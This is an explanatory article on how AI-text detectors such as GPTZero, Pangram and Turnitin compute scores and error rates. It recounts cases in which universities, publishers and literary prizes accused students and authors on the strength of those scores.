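# Institutional Overreliance on AI-Text Detectors and Its Consequences

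## How AI-text detectors work and what their errors mean

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generated a passage of text. A teacher or editor pastes in an essay or manuscript and gets back a score, usually a percentage. GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, went online in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release. Since then, universities, schools, publishers, conferences and literary prizes have used detector scores to accuse, reject or punish writers, some of whom had used no AI. Detectors differ widely in quality and the best have improved greatly, but people still disagree about whether institutions should punish writers on the basis of a score, open an inquiry, or leave scores out of discipline altogether. They disagree partly about what a score means and how often it is wrong, both of which depend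 on how the detector calculates it.

### Perplexity and the comparison of models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "1, 2, 3," for example, it assigns almost all the probability to "4". To generate text, the software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. The software can also run the model on text from any other source and record, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

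Statistical detectors are built on these recorded probabilities. The basic quantity is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define its logarithm as an average over the L tokens of the passage:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. With probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, it would be 100. Language models tend to produce text that other language models predict well, while people choose unexpected words more often, so detectors that use perplexity treat a low score as evidence of AI writing. In its first months, GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness",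 the variation from one sentence to the next, on the theory that human prose is more uneven than a model's.

A detector that relies on perplexity alone can mistake human writing for AI writing, and AI writing for human writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) points out that perplexity methods fail on human documents that were in the models' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. A model that has processed a text many times in training predicts it very well, whoever wrote it. Hans and colleagues call the opposite error "the capybara problem". They prompted GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, a detector finds "capybara" and "astrophysics" very improbable together, and the passage's perplexity was well above the average for human writing.

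Their own detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by running two closely related models over the text. Besides the ordinary log-perplexity it computes a "cross-perplexity", which measures how far one model's predictions at each position diverge from the other's, and it divides the log-perplexity by that figure. The cross-perplexity serves as an estimate of how surprising a machine's continuation would be in the same context. An odd subject raises both quantities, so the ratio stays low if a machine picked the words. The capybara passage scored 0.73, under the detector's threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly flagged it. (For Binoculars a low number points to AI; most detectors run the other way.)

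*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows how much the correction matters. The researchers ran thirteen publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, and treated all of them as human writing. The four detectors that use raw token statistics flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the unedited manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged 0.0%.

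### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier works differently. Its developers collect texts of known origin, label each one human or AI, and feed them to a neural network that outputs a number. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The developers don't specify what AI prose looks like. GPTZero switched to this method in autumn 2023, and its competitor Pangram has used it from the start.

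A detector's accuracy depends largely on the examples used to train it. Emi and Spero, who built Pangram's classifier, began with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that little AI text would be mislabeled as human. They had a language model write "synthetic mirrors" of human documents, texts that closely match the originals' content, so that the classifier couldn't separate human from AI text by topic. Training on random examples soon stopped helping because most were too easy to classify. So they ran a partly trained classifier on the human pool, added the documents it wrongly flagged as AI and their mirrors to the training set, and trained it again.

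A classifier can learn only from the examples its developers give it. If the AI-written examples share a formatting habit, the classifier may learn the formatting. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk and the data cleaning meant to prevent it. It also names the need for diverse data as the main limitation of trained detectors, since they perform worse on kinds of writing and language models missing from the training set. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues more broadly that no program can detect authorship itself, only surface patterns that were associated with authorship in the training data, and that some people naturally write with those patterns. This accurately describes every detector discussed so far, but the number of people who write that way has to be measured.

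More recently, researchers have prompted general-purpose models to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a document. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests this approach and reports few false positives, counting a document as AI-written when the model estimates that AI wrote at least half of it. Watermarking instead adds a statistical pattern to the text as the model generates it, so it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

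### From windows to a percentage

Detectors usually score long documents in pieces. GPTZero's software splits any text that exceeds the model's input length into separate windows, scores each one and combines the scores by a rule; Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as examples. The choice of rule can determine whether a document is flagged. If nine windows of a ten-window essay score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.14, the median is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.95.

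Pangram 3.1, released in January 2026, gives each window a label, a score between 0 and 1 and a confidence level, at a resolution of about 75 words, according to Pangram. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-offs for these scores. A window counts as human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. Pangram calculates the figure for the whole document by counting the windows in each category. In its sample result for software developers, seven windows are AI, two are AI-assisted and one is human, so the "fraction AI" is 0.70.

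A score of 80% from such a product therefore means that about 80% of the text scored above a cut-off, not that the document is 80% likely to be AI-generated. Eight windows that each scored 0.76 would give the same percentage as eight that each scored 0.99.

Anyone who uses the percentage then has to choose a second threshold, for the whole document. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates the share of a book's Pangram windows that are not labeled "Human Written" and sorts books into those with no AI text (0%), light AI text (up to 25%) and substantial AI text (above 25%). Far fewer errors are needed to push a human-written book over the 0% boundary than over the 25% boundary. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 280 windows of 360 words. If one human window in 10,000 were mislabeled, independently of the rest, nearly 3% of entirely human novels would lose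 their "no AI" status, whereas about 70 windows in the same book would have to be mislabeled for it to pass 25%.

AI-text detectors report percentages that measure different things. GPTZero's percentage is the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text, according to a help page updated in October 2026, and "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains a score of 30% on a ten-page paper as roughly three pages of AI-like text. Turnitin also reports a share, but only of the "qualifying" text, which its *AI Writing Detection* help page warns may not be the whole submission. In its early guidance, Turnitin gave confidence as a separate figure, for example 98% confidence that 40% of the text was AI-generated. When a product offers only one number, Adam and colleagues explain, "50%" could mean certainty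 that half the text is AI-generated or an even chance that all of it is. GPTZero added a "Mixed" class to distinguish these two cases.

DeBoer found that many readers mistake the percentage of text labelled AI for the detector's level of confidence. One reader had accused him of using AI because Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words in one of his essays 100% AI, with high confidence. DeBoer says he used none, and when he ran the full essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it 100% human, again with high confidence. He then added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words of his own from 2017. The result was 23% AI by word count, but Pangram returned 100%. Pangram labels text in windows, which probably explains much of this. A passage short enough to fit in one window gets one label, so its percentage can only be 0 or 100. The same words inside a longer document may fall into different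 windows, alongside different text. Knowing this does not make the headline figure more useful to someone who has only that figure.

Even when a detector's score does express confidence, it may not match how often the detector is right. GPTZero describes the ideal as calibration, meaning that among documents that receive a prediction of 79%, the detector should be correct 79% of the time. A detector can be calibrated on its developer's test collection but not at a particular university, because calibration depends on the kinds of text being checked and the proportion that is AI-generated.

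Plagiarism software, by contrast, searches for matching text and produces a source when it finds a match. A teacher can compare the essay with the source, and a student can dispute the comparison line by line. GPTZero's help page distinguishes AI detection, which it calls "a prediction", from plagiarism checking, and gives this difference as one reason not to punish a student on a detection result alone. GPTZero's coloured highlights show which sentences pushed the result towards AI or towards human, but not where those sentences came from. Turnitin displays its AI indicator in the side panel of the Similarity Report, next to the percentage of matching text, so a busy marker could easily take the two figures for the same sort of evidence.

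### Two error rates and a threshold

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags as AI-generated, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts it misses. Testers measure the two rates on separate sets of texts, and one rate is a poor guide to the other. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 human abstracts and on abstracts that language models had rewritten. The detector flagged one of the human abstracts and labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of the rewritten ones fully human, depending on the field of science.

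Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Imagine a detector whose scores run from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5 it catches 95% of AI essays and flags 5% of human ones. At 0.75 it catches 85% and flags 1%, and at 0.95 it catches 60% and flags 0.1%. The program is the same in all three cases; the user has only decided which mistake to make more often. (These figures are invented.)

An admissions office that treats GPTZero's "Mixed" label as proof of AI use has lowered the threshold for flagging an essay, even if it never changes a numerical cutoff. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but the false positive rate rose about tenfold when GPTZero's "Mixed" label and lower-confidence verdicts were also counted.

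A detector's catch rate means little without its false positive rate. Emi and Spero observe that a vendor could catch more AI text simply by lowering the threshold for flagging it, so they compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. Hans and colleagues use 0.01%, because they regard human text wrongly labelled as machine text as the most worrying harm. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because if 2% of essays are AI-generated, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

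### What share of flags are right

Someone who has a flagged essay on the desk wants to know a third quantity, the predictive value: the share of flagged texts that really are AI-generated. It depends on both error rates and also on the base rate, the share of all submitted texts that are AI-generated. Call the base rate b, the share of AI texts that the detector catches t, and the false positive rate f. Out of all submissions, a fraction b × t are AI-generated and flagged, and a fraction (1 − b) × f are human-written and flagged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the correct flags by all flags:

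predictive value = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical university receives 100,000 essays, 10% of them AI-generated, and checks them with the imaginary detector at a threshold of 0.75. The detector correctly flags 8,500 of the 10,000 AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 900 of the 90,000 human-written ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with the catch rate kept at 85%.

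| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8,500 | 900 | 90% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,700 | 980 | 63% |
| 10% | 20% | 8,500 | 18,000 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 8,500 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 1,700 | 10 | 99.4% |

At a base rate of 2%, more than a third of the same detector's flags are wrong, even though its error rates haven't changed, because there are fewer AI essays to find and slightly more human-written ones to flag by mistake. The row with a 20% false positive rate represents a group of writers whose prose a detector often mistakes for AI. If all 100,000 essays came from such a group, two in three flags would be false. Emi and Spero made the same point in 2024 about a competitor, Originality, which flagged 9.24% of the human texts in their benchmark of 1,976 documents. They concluded that most of its flags would be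 wrong wherever human text makes up the vast majority. The formula supports their conclusion. At that false positive rate, even if a detector caught every AI text, most of its flags would be wrong once the base rate fell below about 8.5%.

No institution knows its base rate exactly, and the rate differs between a supervised exam and a take-home essay. A university also cannot assume that the predictive value from someone else's test applies to its own students' work. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports that Pangram 4.1 is rarely wrong when it labels a text as AI, but that result holds for a corpus whose mix of human and AI documents the researchers chose. The false positive rate transfers better to a new setting, provided the human writing there is similar.

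A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, but it is easily mistaken for the chance that a flagged text is human. Pangram advertises a rate of 1 in 10,000, which means that it flags about one of every 10,000 blocks of text that humans wrote. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by someone who runs a romance book community, interprets the figure to mean that if the detector labels a block AI, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human wrote it. In the table's fourth row, which uses exactly that false positive rate, 9 of 8,509 flags are false, or about 1 in 945. With a base rate of 2%, about 1 in 175 flags is false, and with a base rate of 0.1%, about 1 in 10 would be.

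To find out whether Pangram had merely memorised old books, the blogger bought forty-five that had never appeared in digital form, scanned them and submitted all 2.9 million words. The base rate of AI text should have been zero, which would make every flag false, however low the false positive rate. Pangram split the text into 8,029 segments and labelled one AI and three AI-assisted. All four contained tables invented by the AI software that converted the page images into text, in at least one case on a blank page, so the detector made no error on the human prose. This is encouraging but falls well short of proving the advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 8,029 segments would produce 0.8 false flags on average, and none nearly half the time. A rate three times as high would still have about a 9% chance of producing none.

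### Risk over many essays

If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who submits forty honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40). At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.4%. Pangram claims a still lower rate for its newest version, one error in 24,000 documents, The Decoder reports, but even low rates can produce false flags when a writer is prolific or text is checked in small units. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, which misreads the rate elsewhere, uses it correctly to estimate that a novelist with Stephen King's output of about 11.4 million words would have some 32,000 segments and could expect about three false flags in a career.

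The number of false positives depends as much on the unit of text being tested as on the detector's error rate. DeBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT appeared, and at the 0.19% error rate he attributes to Pangram, he expects two or three whole posts to be falsely flagged. He also counts about 18,000 paragraphs, each of which a hostile reader could test separately. An accuser could test an essay piece by piece until one is flagged, then report only that result.

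These calculations assume that errors fall at random, but error rates often depend on the kind of writing. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram's own figures for version 3.3 range from no false positives in 1,058 speeches to 0.49% of 12,769 poems. At that rate, a poet who submits forty poems has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A student who submits forty English academic essays, for which Pangram's rate is 0.02%, has less than a 1% chance. Some detectors also flag certain groups of writers more often than others.

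Clustering changes which students get false flags, even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose the 1% rate comes entirely from one student in twenty, whose style the detector flags 20% of the time, and that it never flags the other nineteen. Over forty essays, about 5% of students would get at least one false flag, instead of 33%, but those students would get eight on average. A disciplinary panel that assumed independent errors would put the odds of eight or more false flags in forty essays at less than one in a hundred million and treat the student's guilt as settled. It would be wrong to do so, because the detector would be repeating the same error each time it misread the student's style.

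### When detectors agree

The same reasoning applies when a teacher runs a flagged essay through a second detector for confirmation. At the university with the 10% base rate, suppose the second detector has the same 85% catch rate and 1% false positive rate as the first. If the two err independently, both flag 7,225 of the AI essays and only 9 of the human-written ones, which raises the predictive value from 90% to 99.9%. If they always flag the same essays, the predictive value stays at 90%.

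Detectors that measure nearly the same thing are likely to be close to that second situation. In the study by Park and colleagues, the four detectors based on token statistics almost unanimously classified the human manuscripts as AI-generated. A panel that treated their results as four independent pieces of evidence would have wrongly found against nearly every author. Combining detectors that use different methods offers better protection. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared an openly available detector with Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, counting every flag as an error. The open detector flagged 1,593 pages and Pangram 4 flagged 2, with none in common. Two flags are too few to establish that the errors are independent, but requiring both detectors to agree would have cleared every page in this sample.

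## How institutions adopted detectors and whom they accused

### A detector inside software that universities already had

In January 2023, a teacher who wanted to check an essay had to find GPTZero, a website built by a Princeton student, and paste the text in. That April, Turnitin added AI detection to the plagiarism checker that many universities already used, so they acquired a detector without seeking one. The feature processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*. It labelled at least 20% of the text as AI-written in just under a tenth of those submissions, and more than 80% of the text in 3.5% of them.

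Turnitin had to correct its detector after teachers had already spent weeks reading its scores. It put an asterisk beside scores under 20%, where false positives were more common, and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. It also changed how the detector handled opening and closing sentences, which had been wrongly flagged more often than others. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, acknowledged that "real-world use is yielding different results" from laboratory tests.

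Turnitin reported a false positive rate below 1% for documents scored above 20%, a rate it had checked on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. If nine in ten of the 38.5 million submissions were human-written, a rate of 1% would have produced about 350,000 false flags in six weeks. Chechitelli advised teachers to use a score to start a conversation with the student. But teachers had told the company they were unsure what they could do after finding AI writing, so many evidently had scores before their schools had decided how to use them.

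Turnitin supplied its AI-writing score by default, so universities that didn't ask the company to withhold it began using the detector before evaluating it. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* explains that the university and other members of Unizin, a consortium of universities, asked to join Turnitin's "suppression list". Neither institutions nor instructors could turn off the score in Feedback Studio, Turnitin's marking tool. Colorado State also objected that Turnitin had not explained how it calculated the score, and that the university had to follow the company's timetable when it needed time to train staff. It set up a faculty-led group to evaluate the tool before adopting it.

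Universities' long contracts with Turnitin made its AI detector easy to add. GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells essay checks to applicants, reports that most universities had signed five- or ten-year contracts before AI detection existed, and that Turnitin then offered it as an upgrade. In 2025, the price for the California State University system was $2.71 per student for plagiarism checking, or $3.12 with AI detection. Supervised exams or interviews about each essay would have cost far more than the extra 41 cents.

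Universities also had few other ways to check, because markers rarely recognise AI writing by eye. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes a blind test at a British university in which researchers submitted AI-generated answers to five undergraduate take-home exams. Markers failed to detect 94% of them, and on average the AI answers scored half a grade boundary higher than the students' own. Meanwhile, AI use appeared to keep growing. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI use, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures come from the detector itself and don't separate cheating from permitted use, but a dean who saw them would still feel pressure to act.

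Some Chinese universities went further and wrote detector scores into their graduation rules. In 2025, Sichuan University limited the AI-generated share of a thesis to 20% in the humanities and 15% in science, engineering and medicine. Because a detector estimates that share, a student who wrote every word can still exceed the limit. The student's practical remedy is to rewrite passages until the score falls.

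### The first accused students

The best-known early accusation relied on ChatGPT itself rather than a detector. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' final essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT cannot recognise its own output and will readily answer yes for text it did not produce. The instructor told the class that they would receive incomplete grades, and the university held back some diplomas while it investigated. Students responded with timestamps from their documents. The university cleared several students and said that nobody had failed the class or been unable to graduate because of the affair.

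William Quarterman, a history student at the University of California, Davis, had faced a similar accusation that spring. His professor ran his exam answers through GPTZero, a tool built to detect AI text, gave him a failing grade and referred him to the office that handles student misconduct. Quarterman denied using AI and said he had panic attacks while the case was open. The university cleared him.

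In 2025, Turnitin's detector flagged assignments by Kelsey Auman, a graduate student in public health at the University at Buffalo, and she had to defend her work in the last weeks of her degree. Before the university cleared her, she started a petition asking it to switch the detector off. More than a thousand people signed it.

Individual stories like these don't show how often universities acted on a score alone, but student advocates see more cases. At the University of Melbourne, the student union's advocacy service told the student magazine Farrago that in the months after the 2023 rollout there was "a lot of panic" and many allegations rested solely on Turnitin's score. The university says it requires staff to consider additional evidence before reporting misconduct. The advocacy service agrees that staff training and new policies in 2025 improved matters, so at least some of the early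 harm came from how staff used the detector.

A few accused students went to court, including Orion Newby at Adelphi University, Haishan Yang at the University of Minnesota and a business student at Yale. Most cases stay inside the university, and the confidentiality rules that protect students also keep the public from learning how many accusations there are. Australian Catholic University is an exception because its internal documents reached a journalist.

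### Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), published by the broadcaster ABC, draws on internal documents and emails from Australian Catholic University (ACU) and on interviews with its students. According to the documents, ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct across its nine campuses in 2024, and about 90% of referrals for investigation related to AI. Some of the referred students had used AI against the rules, but others had not.

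Tania Broadley, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated", though she confirmed that referrals had increased. She said that ACU had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved unauthorised or undisclosed use of AI. ACU would not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused. If the leaked total is right, a quarter of it would be about 1,500 dismissals. That number would not measure wrongful AI accusations, because it includes other kinds of misconduct, and a panel may dismiss a case for lack of evidence without finding the student innocent.

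The leaked figures and the university's are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If half of the confirmed breaches had nothing to do with AI, ACU then confirmed at most about 1,200 breaches in all, unless investigators who suspected AI often found a different offence. The published information doesn't show which of two explanations is right. Either the leaked figures are too high, as Broadley said, or a large majority of referrals ended without a confirmed breach, many of them in a way that the university does not count as dismissal.

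Several accused students told the ABC that they received notice at the end of the semester, had little time to respond and then waited months for ACU to conclude that they had done nothing wrong. In emails that the ABC saw, integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and for their internet search histories. Broadley said that the university no longer does this. A final-year paramedic student supplied dozens of pages of evidence to contest a Turnitin report that had highlighted 84% of his essay. When he asked what other evidence the university had, it sent him the same essay without the highlighting. He said that the officers "don't have a search warrant", but that a student who may have to pay to repeat a unit will do what they ask.

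Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The paramedic student's account is hard to reconcile with that, and Bergin reports that emails and other documents show the university regularly relying on Turnitin's report alone. The accounts may refer to different stages, since an integrity officer can open a case on a score alone and ask the student to disprove it, and a panel can later refuse to convict on that score. The University of Sydney, commenting on the ABC's report, argued that the university carries the burden of proof and that nobody should treat silence or missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

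ACU emailed a nursing student named Madeleine accusing her of misconduct during her final placement, while she was applying for graduate jobs. It cleared her after six months, and her transcript read "results withheld" throughout the investigation. She believes this is part of the reason she was not offered a graduate position, which most employers require of new nurses. No one can know whether a hospital would otherwise have hired her, but ACU did mark her transcript before deciding whether she had done anything wrong.

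The number of referrals caused delays. The university's complaints team told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement notice, and cited high volumes and too few staff. A detector can produce a report on every essay with almost no effort from staff, but each referral needs someone to read the work, write to the student and assess the reply. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and a vice-president of the staff union, said that staff were "struggling to keep up". Several other academics told the ABC that the university had made them responsible for dealing with AI despite their limited knowledge and few resources. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

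According to the internal documents, ACU knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before it stopped using it. Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), a staff notice from March, announced a "pilot" that would remove the AI percentage from 17 March. Lecturers could still refer suspected AI use but had to supply supporting evidence. Other universities had withdrawn detectors earlier. Accusations at ACU continued after it stopped using the software. In September 2025 a student complained online about an allegation that AI had made up a heart rate in an assignment, and asked how else they were supposed to write a heart rate.

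### Distress during an investigation

Madeleine and the paramedic student chose to speak to a journalist, so their experiences may be worse than most. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) describes a more systematic attempt to measure such distress. In a 2024 survey on plagiarism, the researchers asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal misconduct investigation. Twenty-two had, and they completed a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation. The researchers compared their answers with scores from more than 1,000 students who had never been investigated and with norms from more than 2,000 Australian adults.

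More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety, a level that only about 2% of the general population reaches. Half reported severe depression, and only three had normal scores on depression, anxiety and stress. One student, whose case lasted about six weeks during exams, moved back in with family because of the anxiety.

The study covers all misconduct investigations, including those for plagiarism, so it cannot isolate the effect of an AI accusation or of a false one. Only 22 students took part, so "half" means eleven. They were recalling how they had felt, and the researchers had no scores from before the investigations. Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the distress, and the gap from the comparison groups is so wide that poor recall probably can't explain all of it. Universities should therefore expect an investigation to be a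 serious burden on a student even when the case is dismissed. Distress was worse when the process dragged on or seemed punitive, both of which universities control.

### Publishers, prizes and freelance work

Publishers faced a surge of AI text even earlier. Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. He told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that the number had doubled by February 2023 and that he temporarily closed the submission portal. He estimates that his workload has grown by about 30%. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. In his view, an editor who suspects AI should reject the piece without accusing anyone.

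A writer who is rejected privately keeps their reputation but may never learn that a detector was involved. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than twenty years' experience, found out only because a prospective client wrote to her that several detectors had flagged her sample for a book proposal as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client paid for the sample but hired someone else for the full proposal. McGraw blames the flags, while the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Nobody investigated who wrote the sample. Applicants are seldom given reasons they can test, so a false flag is harder to discover and contest in hiring than at a university.

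Book publishers also have a commercial reason to check. United States copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a publisher could pay millions for an AI-written novel that anyone may copy. The Week's *Pangram* (2026), a digest of press commentary, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that publishers have added strict AI clauses to contracts and rely on Pangram to vet manuscripts. Conference organisers have also used detectors. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has rejected submissions after checking them.

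The first large publishing scandal of 2026 concerned *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Readers had complained for months about its repetitive phrasing. FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing* reports that Max Spero, Pangram's founder, tested the book and found that 78% appeared to be AI-generated. Hachette stopped printing it in Britain and cancelled the American edition. Ballard denied using AI herself but said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it. Her statement partly supports the suspicion about the text, but her own responsibility remains in dispute. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) points out that a cancellation looks like confirmation of guilt, even though the publisher may only have doubted that it could secure the copyright.

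Accusations next reached literary prizes. In May 2026, a post by Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, popularised the suspicion that AI had written a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the theory spread quickly, before any newspaper of record had covered it or the organisers had commented. Pangram labelled the story entirely AI-generated and later published an article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction". In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects that the headline rests only on Pangram's own scores. Her objection is sound, because a score cannot confirm itself, however accurate the detector is on average.

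Nobody has established that a detector played any part in Jerry Falade's case, which is also disputed. Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, sold his first novel and a second book to Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, after a fourteen-way auction. Reports of the price range from $2 million to $4 million. *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (Duke, 2026) reports that an editor then accused him of using AI to write portions of the novel. Falade's agents withdrew it at the end of July 2026, telling publishers in an email that they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed (Katsha, 2026, *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*).

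The agents say that they vetted the manuscript with Falade and trusted his assurance that he had not used AI to write or edit it, but that parts of his account later changed. Falade says that nobody asked him about AI and that he did not consent to anyone running his book through detectors. He admits using AI for research but denies using it to write. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages as a record of his writing process. He has hired a lawyer.

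Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) argues that the agents would hardly have given up a commission of probably $300,000 or more without serious reservations. Their decision is some evidence that they sincerely doubted the author, but weak evidence about who wrote the book. An agency also has to sell future manuscripts to the same publishers, so it may lose more by standing behind a suspected author than by dropping an innocent one. The agents never said that AI had written the novel, and they published no evidence that it had.

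Among these authors, the accusation that came closest to being upheld rested on file metadata rather than a detector score. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian author, won a major French prize, the Prix du Roman Fnac, for his debut novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. Nwafor's *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (2026) reported his denial in September, after accusations that AI had written much of the book. A month later his Canadian publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), an outside analysis had found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files. Metadata is information that software stores alongside a text, such as the program that created a file and the time of each change. Unlike a detector score, it can link a file to an AI tool. Boréal conceded that it could not establish exactly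 how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer.

Simbarashe Kundizeza was accused of using AI on the basis of a detector result, but the Caine Prize cleared him after an investigation. The Zimbabwean writer had won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", a short story about a family in an economic collapse. Days later, Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story appeared to be AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that the detector Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said that the story was entirely his own and drew on his life. When it was suggested that the story differed too much from his earlier work, he replied that a writer can change style and improve in five years.

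The review lasted a month. According to The Caine Prize's *Press* page, the organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts and found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He and the magazine also documented the story's development between April and June 2025, including Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet who had inspired it. The trustees found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award on 11 November.

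A person can paste in generated text and revise it for hours, so editing time alone would not have proved much. The correspondence and interviews make that explanation less likely, though no review can show with certainty that a writer never consulted a language model. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza told the Associated Press he was relieved but that the affair "was not necessary in the first place". In October the prize had to investigate a winner it had already announced, without a process in place for handling such concerns. For 2027 it will publish one and require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers.

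In November 2026 a British publisher ran Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*, through the detector Pangram, which suggested that it might be AI-generated. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew the novel from submission. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being cancelled include a two-book agreement in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy. Mertens denies using AI and is taking legal advice. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to support her.

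In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced in an online post, O'Keefe acknowledged that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She also wrote that the concerns had reached her at nine o'clock that morning. The Caine Prize took a month and hired a forensic investigator to examine four drafts. Nobody could have examined Mertens's eleven as thoroughly in a day. An agent with foreign deals in progress has reasons to warn buyers quickly, but she could have paused the sale while someone studied the files.

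Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the novel when two other detectors did not. Pangram may have been wrong, or the others may have missed AI text, and nobody can tell which without knowing the detectors' error rates on similar fiction. Either way, Mertens's prospects depended partly on which detector a publisher used.

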